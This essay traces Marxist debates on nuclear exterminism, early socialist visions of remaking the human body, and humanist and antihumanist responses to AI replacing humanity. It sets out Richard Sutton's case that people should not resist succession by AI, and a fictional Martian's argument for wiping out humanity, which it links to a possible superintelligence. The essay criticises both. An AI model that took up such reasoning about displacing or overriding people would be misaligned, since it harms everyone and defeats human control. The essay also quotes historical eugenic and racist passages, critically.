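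Under Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985, the party's 1986 programme stopped describing peaceful coexistence between states as a form of class struggle. In his book *Perestroika* (1987), Gorbachev argued that nuclear weapons had set a limit to class conflict between countries and that universal human values now had priority. Yegor Ligachev, another member of the leadership, objected in 1988 that international relations still had a class character. Gorbachev also had practical reasons for his view, since the Soviet economy could hardly bear the cost of the arms race. He acted on it in December 1987, when he and Ronald Reagan signed a treaty to destroy all of their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

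### Thompson's exterminism

Some of those missiles had provoked the most serious Marxist debate on the subject. In December 1979, NATO decided to place new American cruise and Pershing missiles in Western Europe. E. P. Thompson, an English historian best known for *The Making of the English Working Class*, became a leader of the campaign against them. In *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization*, Thompson (1980) complained that Marxists kept looking for the interest behind the arms race when there might be none large enough to explain it.

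By Thompson's figures, the two superpowers had 6,500 substantial nuclear weapons in 1960 and 14,200 in 1979, although each could already destroy the other by about 1960. Profit explained some of the growth, as American arms firms lobbied hard for contracts. But the state was always the customer, and the Soviet Union, whose arms makers had no shareholders, was building missiles just as fast. Thompson therefore thought profit contributed less to the danger than ideology and bureaucratic inertia did.

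He found the rest of the explanation in institutions. Laboratories wanted to test improvements, branches of the armed forces competed for money, and planners began work on weapons twenty years ahead, regardless of diplomacy. He reported that Britain spent £1,000 million on upgrading its missiles partly to give the scientists at its weapons establishment something to do. Each side's new weapons gave the other side's laboratories a reason to develop more. Meanwhile, missile flight times had fallen to about ten minutes, so in a crisis technicians might make the decision before any politician could.

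Thompson called this condition exterminism, meaning whatever in a society's economy, politics and ideology pushes it towards "the extermination of multitudes", even though nobody intends that result. He expected a nuclear war to destroy the civilisation of the northern hemisphere but probably not all human life, so he was writing about catastrophe, not strictly about extinction. Peter Frase later used the word differently, for a future in which the rich let the poor die on purpose.

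Thompson's most awkward point for Marxists is that exterminism, unlike imperialism, does not create its own opponent. The people imperialism exploits have a reason to fight back, but exterminism sets two equal sides against each other, and each grows stronger by opposing the other. If he was right, no class has both the special reason to end the system and the power to do it, as Marx thought the workers had. Thompson concluded that exterminism "is not a 'class issue': it is a human issue". He wanted an alliance of churches, trade unions, ecologists, socialists of several kinds and dissidents in Eastern Europe. It had to include people from both blocs, because otherwise each government could dismiss its own protesters as friends of the enemy.

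### The replies

Several Marxists thought Thompson had given up too much. In *Marxism and the Missiles*, Chris Harman (1980) agreed that socialists had a duty to resist the new Cold War but criticised Thompson's theory. Harman belonged to the Socialist Workers Party, which regarded the Soviet Union as a form of capitalism run by the state. On that view, both blocs were competing as firms do, but with missiles instead of cheaper goods, which explains the Soviet arms build-up. This preserves the Marxist explanation only for people who accept an unusual description of the Soviet economy. Others can still accept the point about competition, since states can be forced to keep up with their rivals whatever kind of economy they have.

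The critic Raymond Williams and the American writer Mike Davis replied to Thompson in essays published in *Exterminism and Cold War* (1982). Thompson had adapted Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord, and asked what kind of society factories for extermination would give. Williams, in *The Politics of Nuclear Disarmament*, asked who had given us the hand-mill. He argued that scientists had done much of the basic research for other reasons, but governments then chose to turn it into a bomb and paid for each further step. States that were already burning cities from the air had "consciously sought and developed" nuclear weapons, and if these were people's choices, Williams reasoned, others could choose differently.

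Williams also warned campaigners against simply repeating how terrible nuclear war would be. The people who ran the arms race agreed, and saw this as a reason to have a deterrent. He wanted socialists to offer a different way of living as well as rejecting nuclear weapons, and to make "hope practical, rather than despair convincing".

Davis (1982), in *Nuclear Imperialism and Extended Deterrence*, made a more direct case for a class explanation. He pointed out that Thompson's theory could not explain why the dangerous moments occurred where they did. American presidents threatened to use the bomb over Korea, Cuba and Vietnam. Davis argued that they did so because revolutions in poorer countries threatened capitalism, and nuclear superiority let the United States intervene against them with less fear of a Soviet response. He claimed that Europe had not had a major war crisis since the Berlin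 airlift of 1948–49. That overlooks October 1961, when American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin, but the pattern he describes is otherwise real.

Davis borrowed an idea from the sociologist Hamza Alavi to explain how a class could destroy itself while pursuing its interests. People calculate from their class interests, but they can miscalculate, especially when an opponent is calculating too. Davis called this "class error". The idea is sensible, but it makes class analysis hard to refute, because it can explain both capitalists avoiding a war and capitalists blundering into one. A Marxist who uses it needs an independent reason to expect errors. Thompson had supplied one by pointing to secrecy, haste and military routines. He noted that during the Cuban crisis, American naval commanders following standing procedures had, without the president's knowledge, forced to the surface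 Soviet submarines that were later found to have carried nuclear torpedoes.

Davis made his sharpest criticism on political grounds. He suspected that Thompson had kept the causes vague to keep the alliance broad, since naming a guilty class would drive away some members. Critics outside Marxism also found his account of the causes too vague. Jeffrey Herf (1983), an American historian, objected that real political conflicts drove the arms race and that the Soviet Union had built up its forces in Europe while NATO had not.

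Events have not settled the debate. Thompson expected the superpowers to collide within two decades, and they didn't. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today, so political decisions could reverse the buildup. Fred Halliday's *A Reply to Edward Thompson* continued the argument as communist governments were falling in Eastern Europe. Halliday had classed exterminism among theories that trace the Cold War to pressures inside each bloc, a label Thompson disputed. Halliday himself saw the Cold War as a contest between two social systems. That contest ended when one of the systems collapsed, as his view would suggest. Yet both arsenals remained, and Thompson's account of weapons establishments that keep themselves going explains that better than Davis's or Halliday's does.

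### What a Marxist can appeal to

Thompson called survival a human issue, and many Marxists distrust that kind of language. In *The German Ideology*, Marx and Engels observed that every new ruling class presents its own interest as the common interest of society, so an appeal to "humanity" may hide somebody's privileges. That is a good reason to check such appeals, but survival is about as clear a common interest as there could be. The suspicion applies better to the remedies, because everyone gains if a dangerous project stops, but the harm from stopping it may fall mostly on people who lose their jobs.

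A deeper problem is whether Marxists can make moral claims at all. In *The Marxian Critique of Justice* (1972), the philosopher Allen Wood argued that Marx did not think capitalism was unjust. For Marx, a transaction is just if it suits the mode of production it belongs to. An employer who pays the full value of a day's labour power and then gets more value out of the day meets capitalism's standards, and in *Capital* Marx calls this good luck for the buyer and no injustice to the seller. On Wood's reading, Marx condemned capitalism because it denies people freedom, health, community and the chance to develop their abilities, which are good whether or not anyone has a right to them.

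G. A. Cohen disagreed, because Marx also describes the capitalist's gain as robbery, and to rob someone is to wrong them. The worker gets a fair price by capitalist standards, so Cohen argued that Marx must have had some other standard in mind. Norman Geras, a political theorist who reviewed the controversy in 1985, concluded that Marx did think capitalism was unjust "but he did not think he thought so".

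Both readings give a Marxist reasons to oppose extinction. The goods on Wood's list all require people to be alive. On Cohen's and Geras's reading, a Marxist can add that it is unjust for a few owners to endanger everyone else for their own profit. If a public laboratory shared the benefits of AGI equally and everyone freely agreed to a 5% risk of catastrophe, the complaint about injustice would be much weaker, but the possible loss would be just as large.

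### People who do not exist yet

If future people count, most of those whom extinction would affect have not been born. In the third volume of *Capital*, Marx writes that nobody owns the earth, not even all existing societies together. They only possess it for a time and must "bequeath it in an improved state to succeeding generations". He was discussing farmland, but he compares the present generation to a good head of a household, so he clearly thought it had a duty to later ones. This passage is hard to reconcile with the view that all such duties merely reflect a mode of production.

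Longtermism is the view that protecting the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks of our time. The philosophers who developed it mostly belong to effective altruism, and rich donors have paid for much of their work. Garrison Lovely has nevertheless made a socialist case for it in *Jacobin*. Many socialists have worked for a society they did not expect to live to see, and socialists already have reason to think that markets neglect the future. Unborn people have no money, votes or unions. An investor who discounts the future at 5% a year would not spend even $8 billion today to prevent a $1 trillion loss a century from now.

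The usual left objection to longtermism is that it suits the billionaires who fund it, because it directs attention away from poverty. Even if people use the idea this way, it could still be true. A more serious objection is that longtermism lets huge numbers of future people outweigh almost anything in the present. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between a war killing 99% of humanity and one killing everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because survivors could rebuild and history might continue for millions of years. Parfit thought both wars appalling. But a careless reader could use his argument much as Mao used his own, to treat the death of half the world as a setback from which the species would recover. Socialists should be especially wary of this reasoning, because communist governments have asked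 living people to suffer for a future that never came.

Some socialists will also doubt that anyone can owe something to people who may never exist. They can reject longtermism and still oppose dangerous AI, because if the danger is as near as Jacob Coxon and other insiders think, most of the people it would harm are already alive.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

The Soviet leaders' main argument applies to AI without much change. An AGI that nobody controlled would not spare people for being workers, and socialists could not build anything afterwards. People in every country could also ask a handful of companies in California the Soviet leaders' question about consent. Williams's point applies even more clearly than it did in 1980, because companies announce that they are trying to build AGI and somebody has to approve the money for every large training run. His warning about horror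 applies too, since some of the executives who describe the danger most vividly give it as their reason for building AI first.

Thompson's theory of exterminism fits AI less well, because profit explains far more about AI development than about missile production. A missile brings in money only when a government buys it, while an AI model can earn money from continued use, and a better model earns more. Marxists therefore have less need of exterminism to explain why companies keep developing AI, and more reason to expect those companies to resist attempts to stop them. AI also has many good uses, which makes it harder to unite people against it than against nuclear weapons.

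The nuclear arms race employed many workers and threatened few of their jobs, so Thompson had to appeal to them mainly as human beings. AI, however, threatens to replace workers, which gives them a class interest in resisting it even if they dismiss talk of extinction. A labour movement could therefore be more useful against AI than it was against nuclear weapons, if it demanded more than job protection.

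The nuclear and AI debates differ most in their evidence. By 1980 everyone knew what a nuclear weapon did, because two of them had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Mao and the Soviet leaders disagreed about how many people would survive a war, but neither doubted that the weapons worked. No AI has yet destroyed a city, and researchers still disagree about whether one could escape human control and do so. A socialist who applies Thompson's argument to AI therefore can't be as confident as he was. The case for an alliance across classes depends on first showing that the danger is real, as the two bombings had shown governments before the nuclear arms race began.

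## Early socialist scientists on machines and the future of the human body

E. P. Thompson and his critics disagreed about what drove the arms race, but they all assumed that human beings should survive it. Between the world wars, some scientists on the left had been less sure that humanity should survive. They expected people to change their descendants by breeding, surgery or machinery until those descendants were hardly human, and a few thought this would be progress. Anyone who agrees that it would be progress has less reason to fear an AI that replaces humanity, provided the replacement is good enough.

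### Haldane and the artificial womb

In *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924), the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane recalls a battle of 1915 in which the shell-bursts looked like the main characters and the soldiers like their servants. He wonders whether the novelist Samuel Butler was right to imagine machines taking over people's activities one by one and finally ousting man "from the mastery of this planet". This is close to the modern fear of losing control to AI, but Haldane soon leaves the subject and spends most of the essay on biology, which he expected to change life more than machinery would.

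Haldane thought a widespread enough protest could still stop scientific research, but he didn't expect one. He thought capitalists would protect scientists as "geese which produce golden eggs", competing nations would not give up the advantages of research, and a Labour government would probably support research too. Socialists now make much the same argument about AI, but as a criticism.

His main forecast is written as an essay by an imaginary student 150 years in the future. In it, scientists grow the first baby outside a womb in 1951, France produces 60,000 a year by 1968, and women eventually bear fewer than 30% of British children. A small number of men and women, chosen for their abilities, become the ancestors of the next generation. The student credits this selection with better music and fewer thefts, and claims that civilisation would otherwise have collapsed because of "the greater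 fertility of the less desirable members of the population".

Haldane did not want everything he predicted. He hoped family life would survive, and he made fun of eugenists, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, for supposing that officials should choose people's partners. But he expected the eugenists to get what they wanted by other means, and he gives no sign in the essay of disagreeing with the student about "less desirable" people.

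Clarke (2021), in *A Sketch for a Socialist Transhumanism*, reads Haldane's book as an early socialist version of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. But the book contains little socialism. Haldane agrees with Marx that progress makes injustices worse until people can no longer bear them, but he calls Marx's remedy "somewhat artificial" and doesn't assume that anyone will adopt it. He even welcomes inventions that force people to choose between moral progress and destruction. Welcoming AGI for that reason would be reckless, because the destruction could come before anyone noticed the choice.

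Haldane's essay "The Last Judgment" (1927) is a history lesson for children on Venus 40 million years from now. People on Earth had lived for their own happiness and run their machines on tidal power, which slowed the Earth's rotation and eventually brought the Moon so close that it broke up and destroyed all life on Earth. Most people had minded the death of the species less than their own. A minority had meanwhile bred themselves to live on Venus, losing pity and pride and gaining a new sense through which each hears the voice of the community even in sleep. They killed off the native life of Venus and experimented on the last human arrivals, with whom they could no longer have children.

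In an epilogue, Haldane calls this society a "monstrous ant-heap" and says his own ideal lies somewhere between the societies of Venus and Earth. Yet he ends by warning that humanity will perish unless it proves that the individual's value is negligible beside the destiny of the species. This kind of collectivism has nothing to do with class or ownership, and it could justify sacrificing almost anyone.

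### Russell's reply

The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) answered Haldane in *Icarus or The Future of Science*. He argued that science helps those in power do what they already want to do. Since he thought most rulers wanted bad things, he concluded that science was doing harm for the time being.

Russell argued that if doctors learned to use injections to control emotions through the glands, a government could give the children of the powerful a temperament for command and the children of workers one for obedience. Against these injections, he wrote, "the most eloquent Socialist oratory would be powerless". This would be worse than the loss of leverage that workers face from AI, because workers with no wish to strike would not do so even if they still had leverage.

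Marxists could agree with much of this. Russell thought that only a few people would have any liberty as long as "the sources of economic power remain in private hands". But he observed that reformers imagine people like themselves carrying out their reforms, and that socialists likewise imagine idealists running the socialist state, when ordinary officials will run it. He expected such officials to breed obedient children if they were allowed to choose the parents. The same objection applies to hopes of making AI safe through public ownership.

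Russell saw no technical solution to the problem either. He joked that physiologists could kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with kindness, but would do so only if they were already kind. His remedy was a world government, which he expected one group, perhaps the United States, to impose by force. This has the same defect, since it relies on the kind of ruler he had just given reasons to distrust. He partly admitted this, and wondered whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

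### Bernal's world, flesh and devil

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, the Irish-born physicist J. D. Bernal (1929) thought Haldane and Russell might both be right. The title comes from the Christian list of the soul's three enemies, which Bernal reinterpreted as the forces of nature, the human body, and people's own desires and fears. He asked how far science could overcome each.

To overcome the first, people would leave Earth. Bernal described hollow globes about ten miles across, made mostly of asteroid material, in which 20,000 or 30,000 people would float about with the help of short wings. A globe would need no more government than a modern hotel. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bernal, J D*, writers drew on the book for decades, and the globes have something in common with the artificial worlds of the Culture novels. Bernal expected the globes to multiply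 and compete for sunlight and raw materials until some left the solar system. He seems to have thought that competition would outlast capitalism, since nobody in his account runs a globe for profit.

Bernal called a modern worker's limbs "mere parasites" because they use nine-tenths of the energy in food. He thought Haldane's selective breeding was too slow, so he described a more direct way to change the body, which he called a fable. A person would spend 60 to 120 years on dancing, poetry and love-making in an ordinary body, and then surgeons would move the brain into a short cylinder. An artificial heart, lungs and digestive system would keep it alive, and its nerves would connect to telescopes, microscopes, chemical sensors and mechanical arms. The brain might last 300 years or even 1,000.

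Bernal reasoned that if surgeons could connect a nerve to a machine, they could also connect one brain to another, by wire or by radio. He imagined groups of brains that shared memories and feelings, although each member would keep some individuality. New members would join as old ones died, so the group mind could live for ever. He expected a hierarchy to develop in which some minds did little except keep the others working, and although he was a socialist, he did not object to this.

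The early socialist scientists hardly discussed thinking machines as rivals to humans. Bernal expected people to manufacture artificial life, but only as "ancillary to human activity", and to let it evolve freely only in experiments. Later, people would replace parts of their brains with synthetic ones, until a new kind of life with "none of the substance and all the spirit of the old" took over from humanity. This is the closest he came to describing a machine successor, but it would begin as a person and change piece by piece, unlike an AGI, which a company builds separately and has to give suitable goals. He did not explain how people would keep artificial life under control.

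### A human zoo

Bernal considered the devil the hardest enemy to beat. Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism* (2020) treats the section on the devil as the key to the rest of the book. In a 1968 foreword, Bernal still thought the section was the most important part, though too Freudian.

Bernal knew that most people would hate the changes he described, and admitted feeling the same distaste. He thought rapid change would make the public more hostile but also give more power to the "mechanists" bringing it about, and that the outcome depended on which effect grew faster. The mechanists had always won so far, he thought, but a severe crisis in industrial civilisation could give their opponents a chance. He accepted that either side might be right, but he explained resistance mainly by emotion and paid little attention to what the resisters stood to lose.

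In the last chapter of *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, Bernal suggests that scientists could begin as advisers and gradually become the real rulers. Together with technicians and others who thought like them, they might make up about 10% of the world's population. Everyone else would live in peace and plenty while psychologists kept them in "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". By the time they noticed that something terrifying had happened, they would be unable to stop it. Humans who had altered their bodies might then reduce the numbers of the unaltered in self-defence, or they might move into space and leave Earth as a "human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants did not know they were in one.

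Bernal gave two reasons why humanity might not split in this way. Science needed money, workers and talented recruits from outside, and most scientists felt loyal to the rest of humanity. He expected both to weaken, partly because scientists' curiosity "may be stronger than their humanity". The first reason is the leverage argument again, since ordinary people would be safe only as long as the scientists needed them.

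*The Man of the Future*, a December 1929 newspaper notice in Papers Past, called Bernal's essay "briskly dogmatic". This is a little unfair, because Bernal gave his scheme only "about an even chance" and warned that people confuse the future they want with the one they will get. His own wishes are harder to determine. He called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and regarded daring, even at the risk of destruction, as the essential quality of life, so he clearly sympathised with the mechanised humans. But he also wrote that the zoo ought to please both sides and somehow fails to. He ended by asking whether people would turn away from a future that offended their earliest desires or change those desires to suit it.

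### Shared blood and the superman in Russia

Two Russian Marxists also expected people to remake the body, and reached this view from socialist ideas. In Alexander Bogdanov's novel *Red Star* (1908), a Russian revolutionary called Leonid travels to a communist Mars. HiLobrow's *Radium Age 100 (33)* (2015) lists computers, a planned economy and the freedom to work only as much as one likes among the planet's attractions. Calculating machines show which industries are short of workers, and people then choose where to work.

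Bogdanov's Martians also exchange blood to stay healthy. Cosmonaut's *Economic Circulations* (2020) argues that this gives their comradeship a physical basis, so it doesn't depend only on words and deeds. Bogdanov began secret blood-exchange experiments among friends as early as 1923, according to Times Higher Education's *A Martian Stranded on Earth*, and later founded the first research institute for blood transfusion. Berfrois' *In Russia, death becomes you* explains that he wanted everyone to share equally in the collective health. In 1928 his twelfth exchange, with a student who had tuberculosis, destroyed his red blood cells and killed him.

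The novel's debate about Earth is the part most relevant to AI. Mars is running out of resources, and a Martian called Sterni proposes to exterminate humanity and settle Earth. He argues that humans are too violent to cooperate and that a higher form of life should not make way for a lower one. Netti, whom Leonid loves, replies that life on Earth is different from life on Mars and that nothing could replace it. The Martians decide to try Venus instead, and Leonid kills Sterni. Sterni and Netti are both communists, and Sterni appeals to the interests of socialism in the universe. A socialist who values the most advanced society above existing people would struggle to answer him, or a superintelligence that reasoned the same way.

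Leon Trotsky ended *Literature and Revolution* (1924) by predicting that people would remake the human body. They had already replaced religion with science, and kings with democracy and then soviets, he argued, and they were replacing the market with a plan. He thought they would not then submit to "the dark laws of heredity and a blind sexual selection". He expected them to use artificial selection and training to create "a higher social biologic type, or, if you please, a superman", with the average person reaching the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx.

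Trotsky (1900) had earlier attacked Nietzsche's superman, who has no social obligations and lives splendidly while slaves serve him. In Trotsky's own version, everyone was supposed to become a superman, but he did not explain who would do the selecting or what would happen to people who were not selected. His remarks about wildlife are worrying here, because he wrote that tigers would survive where man allowed them to and that "the tiger won't even notice the machine". Bernal's altered humans would treat ordinary people the way Trotsky's man treats tigers.

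Historians often group Bogdanov and Trotsky with Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian who also wanted science to conquer death and space. He inspired cosmism, a Russian movement that gave humanity a mission in the universe. But Fedorov was a devout Orthodox Christian, not a socialist. He believed that the living had a duty to bring all their dead ancestors back to life, and he wanted other planets partly to house them. Trotsky hoped to improve on earlier people rather than revive them, and he dismissed ideas of life after death as "stupid and humiliating fantasies".

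### Muller's letter to Stalin

Hermann J. Muller, an American geneticist who had discovered that X-rays cause mutations, moved to the Soviet Union in 1933. In *Out of the Night* (1935), he proposed that women volunteer for artificial insemination with the sperm of exceptional men. He thought many women would be proud to bear "a child of Lenin or of Darwin". He predicted that within a century or two most people could have the inborn quality of men such as Newton, Beethoven and Marx. In May 1936 he wrote to Stalin, asking the Soviet government to adopt the plan and presenting it as a socialist alternative to Nazi race doctrine.

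Stalin disliked the idea, and his government was turning against genetics. Muller left the country in 1937. The Soviet authorities shot Israel Agol and Solomon Levit, two geneticists who had worked with him in Texas.

Muller had a socialist argument for his plan. At a eugenics congress in New York in 1932, he argued that nobody could separate inherited ability from the effects of wealth and schooling while children grew up so unequally, so eugenics under capitalism would make the ruling class look innately superior. In 1939 he and Haldane signed a geneticists' manifesto that made a similar case for equal conditions. The argument is sound, but it counts against Muller's own list of fathers, since Darwin was rich and all the men on it grew up in unequal societies. The plan also gave women little role except to bear great men's children.

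Governments practised eugenics in this period. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 under a law it passed two years before Muller's book appeared. Muller wanted selective breeding to be voluntary, and Russell warned that governments would sterilise rebels. But Russell also called reducing "imbecility" by sterilisation "a most desirable object", and he feared that "uncivilized races" would outnumber and exterminate white people. Haldane ranked races by their ideals of female beauty. Socialists who borrow from these writers today should not treat such passages as careless remarks, because the belief that some people's children are worth more than others' made selective breeding attractive.

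### How much of this was socialist

Some of these writers became Marxists only after publishing their visions. Verso's *Red Scientist* places Bernal's book "before and while he was becoming a Marxist", although he had joined the Communist Party in 1923.

| Author and date | Politics at the time | Means of changing people | Thinking machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdanov, 1908 | Marxist and prominent Bolshevik | Blood exchange | Calculators that help planners |
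| Haldane, 1924 | On the left, but not a Marxist until the 1930s; joined the Communist Party in 1942 | Artificial wombs and selection | A takeover that he mentions and drops |
| Russell, 1924 | Socialist, twice a Labour candidate, and a critic of the Bolsheviks | Injections and sterilisation, as dangers | None |
| Trotsky, 1924 | Marxist and Soviet leader | Selection and training | None; machines are tools |
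| Bernal, 1929 | Communist whose Marxism was still forming | Surgery, machinery and linked brains | Synthetic parts of human minds |
| Muller, 1935 | Communist sympathiser, though he had drafted much of the book by 1925 | Artificial insemination | Not a theme |

Socialism matters most in the Russian visions. Without the idea of sharing, Bogdanov's blood exchange would just be a medical treatment, and Trotsky reached his superman by extending economic planning to biology. That extension is doubtful because planners can melt down surplus tractors, but they can't undo a mistake in breeding that way when the result is a person with interests of their own. By contrast, Haldane's artificial wombs would fit into a liberal or fascist society as easily as a socialist one.

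Bernal treated socialism as a stage on the way to government by scientific institutions. He thought a capitalist state would probably never let a scientific corporation grow rich and powerful enough to pursue its own experiments, so the world would first have to pass through "complete proletarian dictatorship". In a secure Soviet state, scientific institutions would then gradually become the government. The workers would thus replace one ruling class with another, contrary to what Marx intended. Bernal was also wrong about capitalism. Without any revolution, private AI companies now raise enormous sums for experiments that outsiders are, as he put it, "less and less able to judge".

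In these books, humans or their descendants inherit the future. Even Bernal's synthetic minds retain the memories of people who once danced and wrote poetry. A socialist who wants to welcome AGI as humanity's successor must also argue that this continuity doesn't matter, as some later theorists of the inhuman have tried to do.

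## Humanist and antihumanist answers to machine successors

Bernal's altered humans would begin as people and keep their memories, but Richard Sutton, a University of Alberta computer scientist, would accept successors that had never been human. Sutton pioneered reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. According to Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he said in 2023 that people "should not resist succession" by AI, even though he thought it might displace them altogether. In a 2015 talk, he imagined that everything had failed and AI had killed everyone, then asked whether it was so bad that humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Sutton's argument isn't socialist, but Marxists who rank societies from lower to higher need a reason to stop the ranking at humanity.

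### The case for succession

Sutton set out his argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

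He concludes that succession by AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. The first claim is true but isn't enough to support his conclusion. Gorbachev and Reagan agreed to destroy their missiles without sharing a view of how to run the world. The fourth claim is plausible for a superintelligence, though the cleverest humans rarely rule. Even if succession were certain, that wouldn't make it good, just as the certainty of death doesn't stop doctors from treating the sick.

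Sutton has other reasons for welcoming machine successors. He sees the universe as passing from dust to stars, planets, life and now designed beings. People can have intelligent children without understanding intelligence, he says, whereas designers will understand what they make. This is a poor description of today's trained models, whose developers, like parents, can make them without fully understanding how they work.

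Sutton told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers. Patel answered that kinship would not be reason enough to hand over the future, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand it to them. Sutton replied that humanity's record is poor and that being here first does not entitle people to the future. But he also said that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with telling people not to resist. Most people have not agreed to succession, and his own first premise implies that nobody can agree on their behalf.

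His position treats three separate questions as one: whether machines could have minds, whether their flourishing would count morally, and whether it would justify replacing people. A machine might reason well and feel nothing, in which case nothing could go well or badly for it. If it could flourish, its flourishing might matter as much as a person's. That still wouldn't justify replacing people, just as a family's happiness wouldn't justify killing its miserable neighbours for their house. *Obsolete* reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "speciesist", or unfairly biased towards one's own species. The charge applies to people who would ignore a machine's suffering because it is a machine, but not to people who simply object to human extinction.

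### Species-being, Fromm and Gorz

Marx gives his fullest account of what makes human life distinctive in the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts*, written in 1844 and first published in full in 1932. He calls this distinctive character species-being. Animals produce what they or their young immediately need, while people can reflect on what they do, choose it freely and make things for their beauty. Capitalism alienates workers from the product, which belongs to someone else and confronts them as a hostile power, and from the work, which they do under orders. It also alienates them from one another and from their species-being, because free activity becomes only a means of staying alive.

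An AI that ruled its makers would be an extreme case of a product dominating the people who produced it. A humanist Marxist can therefore object to it even if it kept everyone well fed. But Marx's description of free, conscious activity doesn't require a biological body, so a machine capable of such activity might have whatever value people have. Gordon quotes Marx's line in the manuscripts that "as society produces man as man, so it is produced by him". If people change along with the society they make, there is no finished human type to protect.

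Erich Fromm (1900–1980), a German-born psychoanalyst, introduced many American readers to Marx's 1844 manuscripts in *Marx's Concept of Man* (1961). In *The Revolution of Hope* (1968), he attacked the principle that people ought to do whatever is technically possible, which he thought had led them to build nuclear weapons. He thought humanlike robots, if possible at all, lay in the future, and he worried more about people who already behaved like robots. His attack on the principle is a good answer to anyone who treats "we will build it" as a reason to build it. His later attempt to trace the worship of machines to an attraction to dead things is less useful. It may describe some enthusiasts accurately, but having unhealthy reasons for loving machines doesn't make their views about machines wrong.

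André Gorz made the more direct argument about AI. The chapter *… Ou vers une civilisation posthumaine* (Gorz, 2003), from his book *L'Immatériel* (*The Immaterial*), describes intelligence as a set of inseparable abilities, including learning, judging, imagining and coping with the unexpected. These abilities develop and make sense only when a creature requires them to pursue a project, desire or need. On this view, a machine that wants nothing isn't intelligent, however well it calculates.

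AI agents now cope with many unexpected obstacles while pursuing tasks, so Gorz's definition is a bad guide to what they can do. He could reply that the tasks belong to somebody else and that the machine has nothing at stake in them. That may well be true, but it would make succession worse, because such a machine could still replace people, and then nobody would be left to enjoy the future.

### Ilyenkov's two answers

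The Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979) argues in *Dialectical Logic* that a person thinks with the help of a brain, and only as a member of society, but that the brain itself does not think. Someone cut off from all social relations would think "as little as a brain isolated from the human body". A potter, for example, learns the form of a jar by handling things that other people have made, so the form is in neither the clay nor the potter's anatomy. Looking for thought in brain tissue is therefore like looking in the chemistry of gold for the reason it serves as money.

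Ilyenkov had already mocked the idea of thinking machines in "The Mystery of the Black Box", a 1968 satire that Keti Chukhrov retells in *The philosophical disability of reason*. An inventor, Adam Adamich, builds machines that improve themselves. One of them, a thinking ear, learns to hear every sound on Earth. It cannot go further, because there is nothing to hear in space, but its program still requires it to improve. The machines create a Black Box that swallows such contradictions, then cut off Adamich's head for excessive thinking and replace it with a memory device. Ilyenkov accepted AI as a technical aid to thought. He was attacking the engineers and scientists who were taking over Soviet philosophy. He thought that anyone who wanted artificial thought would first have to create an entire machine civilisation, independent of the human one.

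Today's models partly meet Ilyenkov's requirement, since they learn from an enormous record of what people have said and made. He would probably have objected that they have only the words, because he held that thought exists in a cycle in which things become deeds and words, and words become deeds and things again. But an AI agent can now write a program, run it and correct it when it fails, and the OpenAI agents that left one another messages on a hidden board had at least the rudiments of social activity. His argument supports a demanding test for machine thought better than it supports the claim that no machine could pass. It also leaves the moral question open, because a machine civilisation that did pass would presumably be thinking.

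Ilyenkov is much less attached to human beings in an earlier essay, *Cosmology of the Spirit* (English translation 2017). e-flux's *Contingency and Necessity in Evald Ilyenkov's Communist Cosmology* dates it to the early 1950s, but it was first published in the late 1980s. Ilyenkov starts from the prediction that the universe will run down into a cold, even haze. He reasons that matter must have some way to renew itself, or it would have run down long ago, and suggests that thinking beings provide it. In his account, after millions of years, a classless society will set off a chain reaction in the smallest structures of matter. The explosion will turn the dying worlds into hot gas, from which new stars and eventually new minds will form. It will also kill everyone who caused it, which Filosofia's *Ilyenkov, Evald* calls collective suicide.

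No known physics supports the plan, and the essay's subtitle calls it a "phantasmagoria". It is still relevant to machine successors because Ilyenkov gives the task to "Humankind (or some other combination of thinking beings)", so he values thought regardless of who does the thinking. However, he allows the sacrifice only at the height of civilisation, when the surrounding worlds are dying anyway, which does not justify risking extinction this century. He also denies that anything higher than thought could exist, since thought could never understand it and it would amount to a god. On this view, a superintelligence would think better than people but would not be the higher stage of the universe that Sutton believes it would be. Ilyenkov's reason is weak, though, because something could exist even if thought could never understand it.

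### Antihumanism about explanation and about nature

Louis Althusser (1918–1990), a French Communist philosopher, argued in *For Marx* (1965) that Marx had abandoned the ideas of 1844 within about a year. The mature Marx, he claimed, explained history by relations of production and not by a human essence that people lose and recover. On this view, competition explains why the Staffordshire pottery owners employed children, and human greed would add little to the explanation. Althusser later called history a process without a subject. E. P. Thompson attacked him for this, and Gordon sides with Thompson, complaining that such a theory leaves out history as real people live and make it.

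The dispute is about explanation. If a historian blames a famine on land ownership rather than on wicked landlords, the people who starved matter just as much. Althusser called his antihumanism "theoretical" for this reason, and accepted that humanism might still have political uses. His theory contains no claim about what is valuable, so anyone who wanted to use it to argue for welcoming machine successors would have to add one.

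Donna Haraway published "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" in the American journal *Socialist Review* in 1985. She used the cyborg, part organism and part machine, as an image for a feminist politics that did not rest on a natural womanhood, since technology had already blurred the lines between humans, animals and machines. She knew that cyborgs came out of weapons research and capitalism. The *Xenofeminist Manifesto* (2015), by a collective called Laboria Cuboniks that included Helen Hester, is blunter and ends "If nature is unjust, change nature!" Gordon prefers it to the 2013 accelerationist manifesto because it pays closer attention to who controls particular technologies.

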